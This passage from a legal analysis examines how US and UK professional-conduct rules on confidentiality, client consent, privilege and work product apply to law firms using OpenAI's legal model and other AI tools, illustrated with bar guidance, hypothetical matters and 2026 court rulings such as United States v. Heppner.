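*Sensitivity of the information.* OpenAI's controls can't change how sensitive a piece of information is, so the same ChatGPT Enterprise settings might be reasonable for a supply contract but unreasonable for a witness's home address. The Illinois ARDC distinguishes sensitive personal information, such as medical records, from ordinary confidential information. For sensitive personal information, it encourages lawyers to add safeguards, seek informed consent or do both.

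*Likelihood of disclosure without more safeguards.* The human-review exclusion makes it less likely that an OpenAI employee will read a chat. With zero data retention (ZDR) on the API, OpenAI keeps very little that could be stolen or handed over. Neither control stops a colleague from seeing material that an ethical wall should keep from them, which may be the more likely leak at a large firm.

*Burden of the safeguards.* The human-review exclusion applies by default for eligible firms, and an administrator can shorten the workspace's retention period or turn off memory in a few minutes, so a firm would struggle to justify skipping these measures. ZDR is more demanding because the firm needs OpenAI's approval and software that uses the API. A global firm can meet these requirements, but a two-lawyer office might reasonably decide not to use ZDR if it also limits what it puts into ChatGPT.

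Firms can't easily enforce ethical walls inside ChatGPT while the Latham & Watkins project is still being designed. This difficulty doesn't excuse a firm that had a simpler safeguard available, and a firm can always keep a matter out of Astra.

The strictest confidentiality measures are not always the most reasonable, because they can interfere with the lawyer's work. If a lawyer removes every name from a merger agreement before uploading it, the model may not detect that the wrong subsidiary signed. Her supervisor also can't check how she reached an answer if she deletes each chat immediately.

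The Illinois ARDC uses the last two factors to excuse firms that might be unable to exclude one client's files because a cloud platform, such as Microsoft 365, had built AI into its basic functions. Such a firm could reasonably work on stronger security instead. This excuse doesn't apply to Astra for Law, because lawyers choose it from a menu. To leave out one client's work, a firm needs to tell the team not to use it for that client and check which files the plugins can reach.

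### Checking the supplier

ABA Formal Opinion 512 applies these duties to generative AI. Lawyers should read a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and related contracts, or consult someone who understands them, to learn who can access the information they enter. For Astra for Law, that means reading the firm's contract with OpenAI and any terms that come with Trusted Access, not the launch announcement. "Legal-grade" is a general marketing assurance, and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that reasonable efforts require more than relying on such assurances.

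The Washington State Bar Association recommends three tests from its 2012 opinion on cloud storage: how the supplier's promises compare with industry practice, how well the supplier has kept them, and how it handles information. Promises not to train on business data are now common, but the human-review exclusion may go further than most suppliers' terms on the first test. A firm applying the second test might ask about the API audit events that OpenAI failed to record in February 2026. The Association also expects lawyers to repeat the review at suitable intervals because suppliers' terms and the technology change.

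A firm that buys Harvey or Legora has to check both the vendor and OpenAI. In the Illinois ARDC's terms, OpenAI is the vendor's "subprocessor", a company that handles the firm's data on behalf of the firm's supplier. The relevant privacy terms are those the vendor negotiated with OpenAI, which the lawyer may never have seen. According to the Illinois guide, a reputable vendor should name its model suppliers before the firm buys a licence.

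Under the State Bar of California's guidance, lawyers must limit which firm systems an AI agent can access, and must not let it send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. A California firm that lets GPT-6 Astra use email should therefore require a person to approve each message.

### Tools that learn, and clauses that don't explain

Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, meaning one that learns from what users type. Such a tool could repeat one client's information in an answer to someone else. The ABA's ethics committee was concerned about disclosure inside the firm as well as outside it, since a colleague behind an ethical wall could receive the answer.

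OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, so ordinary use of Astra for Law shouldn't trigger this requirement. But a firm can create the same risk itself. If it loads 500 old settlement agreements into a custom GPT that every lawyer can open, a lawyer who asks what a typical defendant pays could get a figure from a confidential settlement, even though the model wasn't trained on the agreements. The committee's reasoning applies to that case even if the custom GPT falls outside its definition of self-learning.

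When a lawyer needs a client's consent to use an AI tool, Opinion 512 requires her to give the client her best judgement about why she wants to use it. She must also explain the specific risk, what kinds of information she would disclose, how others might use it against the client, and how the tool would help. A general clause in the engagement letter, the contract in which a client hires a firm, isn't enough, so "The firm may use artificial intelligence in providing its services" would fail. A standard clause can't contain most of the required information because the firm usually writes it before it knows what the client's documents say.

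The ABA and the Washington State Bar Association both recommend using the engagement letter to record what lawyer and client agreed about AI. A firm could attach a page naming Astra for Law, the settings it will use and the documents it will keep out of the tool, and update the page if the matter becomes more sensitive.

### Where regulators differ

ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, as Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out, and each state interprets its own rules. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026) states the common starting point that AI creates no new ethical duties and lawyers must apply the existing ones to it. Regulators differ more over how much lawyers must tell clients and how much requires client consent. Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)*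 (2026) singles out West Virginia as notably strict.

| Guidance | Telling the client | Getting consent |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | If the client asks, if the client's terms require it, or if AI output will influence an important decision | Before entering client information into a self-learning tool |
| Washington State Bar Association (2025) | Sometimes unnecessary for a legal tool with adequate confidentiality terms | In some sensitive matters |
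| Illinois ARDC (2025) | Encouraged, with a right to opt out, even for ordinary confidential information in a business tool | Encouraged for sensitive personal information, as an alternative or addition to stronger safeguards |
| State Bar of California (2026) | The lawyer must consider it | Before entering confidential information into a tool that may present material risks |
| Florida (2024) | As part of asking for consent | Recommended before a third-party tool receives confidential information |
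| West Virginia (2024) | Before using AI in the representation | In writing |

A firm using Astra for Law on an ordinary contract might not need to explain this to a Washington client, but might need to notify an Illinois client and ask a West Virginia client for written consent. A firm that works across several states could simplify this by giving every client the Illinois notice and seeking written consent where a state expects it.

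The Washington opinion is also less permissive than its general statement suggests. In one of its examples, a personal injury lawyer doesn't tell her client that she is using an AI research and drafting tool, which her firm has bought and tested. The Association lists her failure to get the client's approval among the problems. The opinion doesn't specify the tool's confidentiality terms, so a Washington firm can't be sure that good terms would have changed the result.

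California's position may soon change. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider addressing AI agents, and the updated guidance was part of the response. The State Bar is also considering amendments to the binding rules of conduct. Public comment on them closed on May 4, 2026, according to *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026).

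In February 2026, the Oregon State Bar gave qualified approval to AI agents that interview prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Someone who describes his arrest to a website's agent has disclosed it before any lawyer could explain the risks. A firm that builds such an agent should explain those risks briefly on the screen before the first question.

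In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. That provision has no equivalent of implied authority or the "reasonable efforts" standard, so as written it is stricter than Rule 1.6. English firms still routinely use outside technology suppliers, under contracts that bind the suppliers to secrecy. UK data protection law also generally requires a firm to tell individual clients which companies, or kinds of company, receive their personal data. A London firm may therefore have to mention its AI supplier in a privacy notice even when a Washington firm would not have to tell its clients.

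### Has the client already decided?

A firm should check a client's instructions before deciding whether to tell the client about AI or ask for consent. Many companies send their law firms written rules, known as outside counsel guidelines, on matters such as billing, staffing and data security. If the guidelines forbid AI, the firm cannot rely on implied authority, which comment 5 makes subject to the client's instructions. The State Bar of California likewise requires lawyers to follow any client guidelines that restrict AI. One setting for the whole firm may not satisfy every client. OpenAI acknowledges that Gilbert + Tobin, for example, handles information subject to different client requirements.

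The difficulty is often that the client wrote the guidelines with another product in mind. The clauses below are invented, but they show how ordinary wording could apply to Astra for Law:

| If the guidelines provide that | Then for Astra for Law |
|---|---|
| "The firm shall not use public AI tools such as ChatGPT" | Ask the client. ChatGPT Enterprise isn't a public tool, but the clause names ChatGPT |
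| "No AI provider may train on our data" | OpenAI's default terms comply, as long as nobody opts in |
| "No AI provider may retain our data" | Don't use ChatGPT Enterprise, which stores chats. The API with ZDR may comply, depending on the features the firm uses |
| "The firm must obtain approval before using AI" | Get approval first, and name the product, since approval of Harvey may not cover ChatGPT |
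| "The firm must disclose AI use on request" | Keep a record of which matters used it |

If a clause is unclear, the firm shouldn't interpret it in its own favour. Sending the client's legal department a short email is much easier than arguing after a leak about what "public" meant.

If the guidelines don't mention AI, the firm has to decide separately whether to tell the client and whether it needs the client's consent. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who relies on an AI estimate of the chance of winning at trial may have to tell the client, because the estimate will influence whether the client settles. But she may not need consent to disclose information if her question to the AI included no confidential facts. When the firm does need consent, telling the client may not be enough, because silence after a notice is weak evidence of an informed choice.

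### Does "no training, no retention" make consent unnecessary?

A firm might argue that if OpenAI neither trains on client material nor keeps it, the client has nothing to consent to. The argument needs four premises:

1. OpenAI does not train on the material.
2. OpenAI keeps no copy.
3. Sending material to a company that neither learns from it nor keeps it does not reveal it in the sense that matters under Rule 1.6.
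4. Neither the client nor the circumstances call for more protection.

OpenAI's commitment not to train on a firm's data is a default, and someone at the firm could opt in. ChatGPT's memory can also carry a client's details into later chats without any training. The firm can control both risks by restricting who may change the training setting and by turning memory off. It can then rely on the commitment when it uses OpenAI directly. If it works through a legal software product, it needs the same commitment from the software company.

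The claim about retention is false for ChatGPT Enterprise, which stores chats. The Illinois ARDC also objects that even when the model itself retains nothing, a supplier may keep monitoring logs, often for 30 days, and people may read them. OpenAI's version of ZDR largely meets this objection because it keeps content out of those logs. The remaining exceptions are narrow if the firm sends the memo inside the request and avoids features that store files. The claim is then close to true, although a legal product that also uses another company's model might reintroduce such logs.

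The most disputable step is the inference that information isn't revealed if no copy is kept. Rule 1.6 forbids revealing information even to a listener who soon forgets it. The reply is that no person hears anything when software processes a memo. Lawyers already send secrets through telephone and email companies without asking each client, and comment 19 doesn't require special security if the method of communication offers a reasonable expectation of privacy. This reply is persuasive for ordinary business documents but weaker for files likely to set off a safety check, because people at OpenAI review some flagged images even under ZDR.

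The last premise depends on the matter, so no product setting can make it true, and a firm has to check it each time. The client may have forbidden AI, a court may have restricted the documents, or a leak may put someone in danger.

The argument therefore works for ordinary commercial material that a firm sends through the API with ZDR, in a state that doesn't expect consent for every use of AI. A firm using ChatGPT Enterprise can argue only that its contract, the human-review exclusion and prompt deletion amount to reasonable protection. That may well be enough for a routine matter, but the firm can't claim that OpenAI keeps nothing. Neither argument excuses the lawyer from telling the client about AI when the client asks.

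### Contract review for a client that permits AI

Suppose a supermarket chain asks its law firm to find the price-increase clauses in 80 supply contracts. The chain's guidelines allow generative AI if the AI vendor doesn't train on the chain's data and a lawyer checks the results. They also require the firm to name its tools on request. The firm plans to use Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise.

The chain already allows AI, and OpenAI's default terms meet the chain's condition on training. The chain's own lawyers wrote the guidelines, so they need less explanation than most clients. Under the comments to Model Rule 1.0, a lawyer doesn't have to explain what the client already knows. The firm can probably go ahead without asking for separate consent, though it must name Astra for Law if the chain asks.

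But the guidelines don't mention storage, and the chain may not know that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise chats until somebody deletes them. A careful partner would mention this in the email confirming the job and give a date for deleting the files. In West Virginia, that email could also ask the chain to confirm its consent in writing.

The contracts may contain confidentiality clauses of their own. A supplier might have allowed the chain to show its prices only to "professional advisers". It is debatable whether that term includes a company that processes documents for the adviser, and a breach could expose the chain to a claim even if the firm had followed every professional rule. The firm could check the clauses by hand in a few contracts before uploading the rest, and ask the chain about any that look strict.

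If the chain's guidelines had also banned retention, the firm would have to use the API with ZDR and should send each contract inside a request. A searchable index of all 80 contracts on OpenAI's servers would be more convenient, but OpenAI would have to store it.

### A sealed criminal case

The analysis is very different for a bookkeeper who has agreed to testify against the drug traffickers who employed him. A judge has sealed his case because the traffickers might kill him if they learned he was cooperating. His lawyer has 3,000 pages of messages and wants a chronology before his sentencing. She is considering using Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise, and he has never mentioned AI to her.

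The lawyer should read the court's order before she speaks to her client. The Washington State Bar Association notes that court orders and agreements about evidence may limit what a lawyer can share with an AI tool. If the order lets only the defence team and its experts see the messages, she probably can't share them with OpenAI, even if the client consents, because he can't waive the order. She would have to ask the judge for permission, in a filing that is itself under seal, or do the work another way.

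Even if the order allows the lawyer to use the tool, she still needs her client's informed consent. She can't safely rely on implied authority, because the danger to his life is a very clear "special circumstance" under comment 5. The Illinois ARDC also warns that a business tool without zero data retention (ZDR) may be inappropriate for sensitive personal information, especially without informed consent. ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't meet even the ARDC guide's loose definition of ZDR, because OpenAI can take 30 days to finish deleting a chat.

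She can also describe alternatives to him. She could ask Astra for Law a general question about sentencing law without giving facts from the case. A paralegal could build the chronology by hand. The firm could run a smaller model on its own computers, which the Illinois ARDC describes as offering the highest level of control over storage and processing. Removing the names from the messages would give only limited protection, because dates and amounts could still identify him to the people he worked for.

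An adequate explanation to this client would cover these points:

- **The task.** The lawyer wants software to put the messages in date order. She expects this to take two days instead of two weeks, which would leave her more time to prepare for sentencing.
- **What she would send.** OpenAI, an outside company, would receive the messages, including his name and the traffickers' names. She would not send her notes of their conversations, his current location or anything about his family.
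- **Who could see it.** OpenAI's staff don't read the firm's chats by default, but there may be exceptions, and she should tell him which ones OpenAI has confirmed. She should also name the people at the firm who could open the chat.
- **How long it would stay there.** OpenAI would store the material until the firm deleted it, and then for up to 30 more days. A court or a legal duty could make OpenAI keep it longer.
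- **What OpenAI would not do.** It would not use the messages to train its models.
- **What could go wrong.** A break-in at OpenAI, a mistake at the firm or a court order could expose the messages. She thinks the chance is small but can't give him a number. If it happened, the traffickers could learn that he is cooperating and try to hurt him or his family.
- **Errors.** The software might miss a message or give it the wrong date, so she would check the chronology against the originals.
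- **Legal protection.** Prosecutors or others might argue that using an outside tool weakened the legal protection for some of the material. She should explain how strong she thinks that argument is.
- **Other ways to do it.** A paralegal or software on the firm's own computers could do the job. She should tell him what each would cost and whether it would be ready in time.
- **His choice.** He can refuse, and she will represent him just as well. He can also change his mind later, but deleting the messages wouldn't undo a leak that had already happened.

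The lawyer should discuss consent with her client in person. If he is in jail, other people may hear his calls or read his letters, and a consent form in his cell that mentions testimony could by itself expose him. He can sign a copy that she takes back to the office. She could also ask him to describe the risk in his own words, because a signature wouldn't show whether he understood it.

If a client refuses consent, the lawyer has to tell everyone working on the case and block any plugin that could reach the client's file. Otherwise, a paralegal who doesn't know about the refusal might later upload confidential messages.

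## Attorney-client privilege and work product

The bookkeeper's lawyer also has to tell him whether her choice of software could let prosecutors obtain his file. The 3,000 pages of messages were never privileged, because he exchanged them with traffickers, not a lawyer. His lawyer could normally withhold the chronology from prosecutors, because she is preparing it for his sentencing. Whether sending the material to OpenAI puts that protection at risk depends on two legal tests that judges have only recently begun to apply to AI.

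### What each protection requires

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that both intend to keep confidential, that they do keep confidential, and that they make to get or give legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) takes this three-part test from a 2011 appeals court decision and adds that courts apply the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

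The test for work product is whether a party or its representative prepared the document because of litigation. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) sets out this test for civil cases in federal court. Unlike privilege, work product doesn't require communication with a lawyer, so a litigant's private notes for trial can qualify even if they aren't privileged. If nobody expects a lawsuit, a law firm's memo on a takeover isn't work product, though it can still be privileged.

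### How a client loses them

Voluntarily sharing a communication with an outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but disclosing work product ends its protection only if the disclosure is to an adversary or makes an adversary likely to get it. This is because the work product rule exists to stop one side from taking the other's preparation.

Clients keep their attorney-client privilege when their lawyers use interpreters, copying services or file-storage companies, because these outsiders help the lawyer do the work and have to keep it private. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to a client's conversations with an accountant who worked for the law firm. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter, who helps the lawyer understand what the client is saying. But the privilege would not apply if the client wanted the accountant's advice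 rather than the lawyer's.

The same court later took a narrower view. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), a company's lawyer had asked an investment banker about a proposed deal to give better tax advice. The court held that the conversations weren't privileged because the banker was supplying new information, not translating what the client had said. An opponent could use that case against a firm that asks an AI model for new analysis. The firm would reply that it was using software under its own control, as it does when it searches a database.

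### United States v. Heppner

Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to. He typed in some information he had learned from them, and later gave them the results. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

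Heppner's lawyers claimed both attorney-client privilege and work product protection, and prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the court decided. Judge Rakoff, a federal district judge in New York, ruled against Heppner on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later. He believed that no American court had decided the question before.

On privilege, he went through the three elements:

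- **A lawyer.** Claude isn't one, and for the judge that was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had compared typing into an AI tool with using an online word processor. He answered that a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It allowed disclosure in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. The judge also cited a January 2026 ruling from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which found that users had no substantial privacy interest in chats they had voluntarily given to the company.
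- **Legal advice.** He called this a closer question, because Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But they hadn't directed him to, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude. When prosecutors asked Claude for legal advice, it answered that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't help Heppner, since a document that isn't privileged doesn't become so when a lawyer receives it.

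The judge added that if counsel had directed the work, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent, and he cited *Kovel*. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) describes these remarks as more interesting for practising lawyers than the result. However, the judge didn't need them to decide the case, so they aren't binding.

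A footnote in the ruling is more worrying for law firms. The judge wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by giving it to an AI company, just as he would have by telling any other outsider. If that were true of every AI supplier, a lawyer would waive privilege in a client's memo by uploading it to Astra for Law. But the footnote also relies on Anthropic's privacy policy, and it concerns a client acting alone on consumer terms.

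The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them. The judge declined to follow a 2021 decision from his own district that had protected a litigant's material without requiring a lawyer's direction.

Lawyers have criticised the reasoning more than the outcome. KJK's *Confidentiality, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) argues that the absence of a lawyer and of any purpose of getting legal advice would have decided the case without the confidentiality analysis, which it considers the least careful part. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. This example is a good test of the confidentiality reasoning because the defendant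 would be writing to a lawyer for legal advice, so only that reasoning could defeat the privilege. The Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision on the ground that a chatbot is something people converse with.

### Warner v. Gilbarco and the later rulings

On the day Judge Rakoff announced his decision, Magistrate Judge Patti protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Patti, 2026). Sohyon Warner was suing over her employment without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded every document about her use of AI. Patti, whose pretrial rulings a district judge can review, held that the material was work product and that Warner hadn't waived protection, because ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons" and using them doesn't disclose anything to an adversary.

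He also found that the companies had asked too late and that the material was irrelevant, or at best too marginal to justify the demand. Because he had these other reasons, his view of work product carries somewhat less weight. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that he didn't decide whether attorney-client privilege covered the chats.

Several other trial courts ruled on the question during 2026:

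| Case | Court | Who used the AI tool | Was the material work product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, February | Federal district judge, New York | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No |
| *Warner*, February | Federal magistrate judge, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | Federal magistrate judge, Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but he had to name the tool |
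| *Tate v. Legacy*, June | Texas Business Court, a state trial court | A party with lawyers | Yes, apart from some pages |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | New York Supreme Court, a state trial court despite its name | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Shealy v. Seaside*, by August | Massachusetts Superior Court, a state trial court | The romantic partner of a party with lawyers | No |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, October | Federal trial court, Florida | A defendant | Only with evidence for each document |

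*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, June 2026) called *Heppner* the lone outlier and attributed the different results mainly to different facts. That explanation fits cases involving people without lawyers, who have to do a lawyer's job themselves. It fits *Tate* less well, because the party there had lawyers. The Texas judge relied on a state rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party", whether or not a lawyer asked for it.

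*Shealy* later reached the opposite result. Earl Wade Shealy received a letter about a possible loan default, and his partner put it into ChatGPT to draft a reply. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney*, the judge held that neither the partner nor ChatGPT counted as his representative. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that such material has no protection "unless performed at the direction of counsel".

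These rulings conflict over people who have lawyers but use AI without telling their lawyers. They differ partly because *Heppner* was a criminal case, to which the civil rule did not apply, and because Shealy's partner, not Shealy, wrote the prompts. Even so, a manager who uses ChatGPT to prepare for a lawsuit could reasonably expect to keep the chats private in Texas but have to hand them over in Massachusetts.

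The opinions on whether using a public AI tool waives work-product protection conflict less than Akin suggests in *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), which describes an emerging split. Judge Rakoff decided that Heppner's documents had never been work product, and his footnote on waiver concerned attorney-client privilege. The judges in *Warner*, *Morgan*, *Tate* and *Assini* all held that using the tool doesn't by itself waive the protection.

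The courts disagree about confidentiality. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, compares AI tools with Gmail and thinks people can reasonably expect some privacy even though a company stores what they type. The *Assini* court found this persuasive, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*. The plaintiffs in that case had subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the defendant's whole ChatGPT account, and the judge blocked the subpoena. But both decisions concerned work product. *Heppner* appears to be the only one of the seven decisions to rule on attorney-client privilege, and no appeals court has settled any of these questions.

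### What OpenAI's terms can change

OpenAI's contract can help a firm prove confidentiality. Anthropic's policy counted against Heppner because it allowed training and broad disclosure. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and the exclusion of a firm's chats from human review supports the argument that they stay private. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI also has little to disclose.

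Whether a lawyer was involved, whether the person was asking for legal advice, and whether anyone expected litigation all depend on who asked the question and why, not on the terms.

Lawyers disagree about whether enterprise terms are enough even for confidentiality. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that they are, and that using such a service wouldn't count as disclosure to a third party under *Heppner*. GC AI's *Legal AI Tools and Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) goes further and claims that its own product preserves privilege when people use it under a lawyer's direction, but GC AI sells that product. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* (2026), however, warns that enterprise versions may contain the same permission to disclose data to regulators and others.

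Clark Hill's warning is a good reason to read the contract, but a clause that lets OpenAI obey a court order shouldn't defeat privilege. Email and cloud storage companies must obey court orders too, and lawyers don't lose privilege by using them. A clause that lets the supplier disclose material when no law requires it would be much more damaging, because Judge Rakoff relied on such a clause.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an enterprise AI contract preserves attorney-client privilege. None of the rulings in Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) depends on such a contract. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public tools, other suppliers' privacy policies and a lawyer's own use of AI among the questions that *Heppner* left open.

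### A client alone with a consumer chatbot

Suppose the manufacturer's finance director pastes the law firm's memo on buying the rival into his personal ChatGPT account and asks whether the lawyers are exaggerating the risks.

Under *Heppner*, his chat isn't privileged. It isn't work product either if the company doesn't expect a lawsuit. The memo was privileged when he received it, but the rival could later argue that he waived the privilege by pasting it into the chat. The company might answer that the privilege belongs to the company, not him. That defence works better for a junior employee than for a senior manager, who may have authority to waive it.

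### A client acting on a lawyer's instructions

The result could be different if the lawyer had asked the finance director to use the chatbot. To advise on competition law, she might ask him to make a list from the sales records of the markets in which the two companies compete.

This is close to the situation Judge Rakoff had in mind when he cited *Kovel*. The lawyer would improve her position by writing to the finance director before he starts, explaining what she needs and why, and asking him to send the result only to her. A message written after a dispute begins would be much less convincing. The sales records themselves would remain ordinary business documents that the other side could request.

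But her instruction wouldn't change the terms of his personal account, so the confidentiality problem would remain. She should have him use a tool that the company or the firm has under a business contract.

### A firm lawyer using Astra for Law

An associate who uploads the memo to Astra for Law starts with a stronger claim to privilege than Heppner had. The firm wrote the memo to advise its client, so the memo is already privileged, and the only question is whether uploading it waives that privilege. The firm also has a good argument that the associate's prompts are privileged, because they can reveal the client's confidences and the firm's advice.

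The firm would argue that OpenAI is a service provider whose contract protects the material. That argument is probably right if the associate uses the firm's workspace and the contract has the terms the firm thinks it has. An opponent would cite the *Heppner* footnote. The firm can't rely on work product instead for a takeover memo unless it can show that someone expected litigation, so the confidentiality terms matter more in deal work than in a lawsuit.

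Litigators have stronger authority for protecting their prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors suing OpenAI had their lawyers test whether ChatGPT would reproduce material from their books. A magistrate judge ordered them to hand over the tests that didn't support their claim. The district judge reversed that order because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT (McGuireWoods, 2024). The prompts were therefore opinion work product, which courts protect most strongly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* (2025).

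The *Tremblay* lawyers waived protection for the prompts behind the results they used in their complaint, but not for their other prompts. A firm that relies on an Astra answer as evidence should therefore expect to hand over the prompt that produced it, but should be able to keep the rest of its research private.

An expert whom the firm hires to testify doesn't get the same protection. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) reports that in May a federal court in Connecticut ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert used to narrow a set of documents, because they were part of her method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's ruling that prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete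 record of the prompts. If an expert uses Astra for Law, the firm should save every prompt and assume the other side will read it.

### A company employee without a lawyer

OpenAI's November invitation to all ChatGPT Enterprise customers makes another case more likely. A purchasing manager at the manufacturer asks Astra for Law whether the company can end a supply contract early, without consulting the legal department. Trusted Access covers lawyers and people they supervise, so she may not be entitled to use the model, but in this example the company's settings let her choose it.

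Her company's contract may well keep the chat confidential, but that isn't enough for privilege, because she hasn't communicated with a lawyer. Bloomberg Government makes the same point about all enterprise tools used by non-lawyers. She might have a better argument than Heppner about purpose, since she is using a product built for legal analysis and he used a general chatbot that disclaimed legal advice. But Judge Rakoff considered the lack of a lawyer sufficient by itself to defeat privilege.

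Forwarding the answer to the company's general counsel wouldn't make the original chat privileged. The manager would do better to email the general counsel first. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The general counsel could then run the question herself, or ask the manager to do it and send back the result.

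If the supplier has already threatened to sue, the chat might be work product, depending on the court. In *Fontainebleau*, the court refused to protect a defendant's AI chats as a group and required evidence that particular materials were prepared in anticipation of litigation. The manager would struggle to provide that evidence a year later if the chat contains only a question about a contract. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) recommends developing documentation practices to support privilege claims. An accurate line at the top of the chat naming the dispute and the lawyer who asked for the work would be a start.

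### Confidential documents from the other side

A firm's file also contains documents it received from opponents, often under a protective order, which is a court order limiting what each side may do with the other's confidential material. These documents aren't the client's secrets, so the firm has to read the order, rather than rely on privilege, to determine whether it may put them into Astra for Law.

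In *Morgan*, Judge Dominguez Braswell set conditions that a business contract might meet. The AI supplier must have agreed not to store or use inputs to train or improve its model, and not to disclose them to anyone unless the service requires it. Any third party that receives them must accept equivalent obligations. The supplier must delete confidential material on request, and the party using the tool must keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that the conditions would rule out most free and cheap tools, and that people without lawyers might not be able to afford the alternatives.

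OpenAI's business terms appear to satisfy the order's condition on training. A cautious firm would still ask whether the condition's wording also forbids ordinary storage of chats, and whether OpenAI's 30-day deletion period is short enough. The order doesn't require that the tool's terms rule out human review. The plaintiff proposed banning tools whose terms allow people to review the data, but the judge found his wording too limited and vague.

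Other courts have been stricter. Arnold & Porter notes that in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas prohibited the use of consumer AI tools on any material exchanged in the case, including documents that weren't confidential.

A more recent Kansas ruling concerns Codex, one of the products in which OpenAI first offered Astra for Law. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, had given Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files on his computer. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a magistrate judge decided on December 2, 2026, that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had breached the protective order because he hadn't first certified in writing the safeguards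 it required. A lawyer could make the same mistake by opening a case folder in Codex, even without attaching any documents.

### What a Rule 502(d) order can protect

Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with the case before it does not waive privilege or work-product protection. Suppose the rival sues over the manufacturer's bid, and the firm hands over 40,000 documents, including an Astra for Law chat that summarises the privileged memo. With a suitable order in place, the firm can demand the chat back, and the rival can't argue that the disclosure waived the privilege. The order also applies in other federal and state proceedings, so a shareholder who sues later can't make that argument either.

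Without an order, the firm would usually have to rely on Rule 502(b) and show that the disclosure was inadvertent, and that the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. If Astra for Law had helped choose the documents, the two sides could spend months arguing about whether the firm had checked the choices carefully enough.

A protective order from June 2026, which Nelson Mullins (2026) makes available, provides that "inadvertent production" of privileged material is not a waiver. An opponent could still argue that a particular production wasn't inadvertent. A firm can avoid that dispute by asking for an order that covers any production in the case, inadvertent or not. The June order also bans ChatGPT's consumer products and similar public AI services, so a firm bound by it would have to confirm that its Enterprise workspace falls outside the ban.

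A 502(d) order can't make an unprivileged chat privileged. It wouldn't have helped Heppner, because in the judge's view his documents had never qualified for protection. It also wouldn't help the finance director who pasted the memo into his personal account months before anyone sued, because that disclosure had no connection with a pending case.

It is less clear whether an order could cover a firm that uploads privileged documents to Astra for Law during a lawsuit. The firm could ask the judge to name the tool in the order and state that using it for the case waives nothing. This would be worth trying, but parties usually seek these orders for documents they give to the other side, and a later court might question whether the rule applies to documents shared with an AI supplier.

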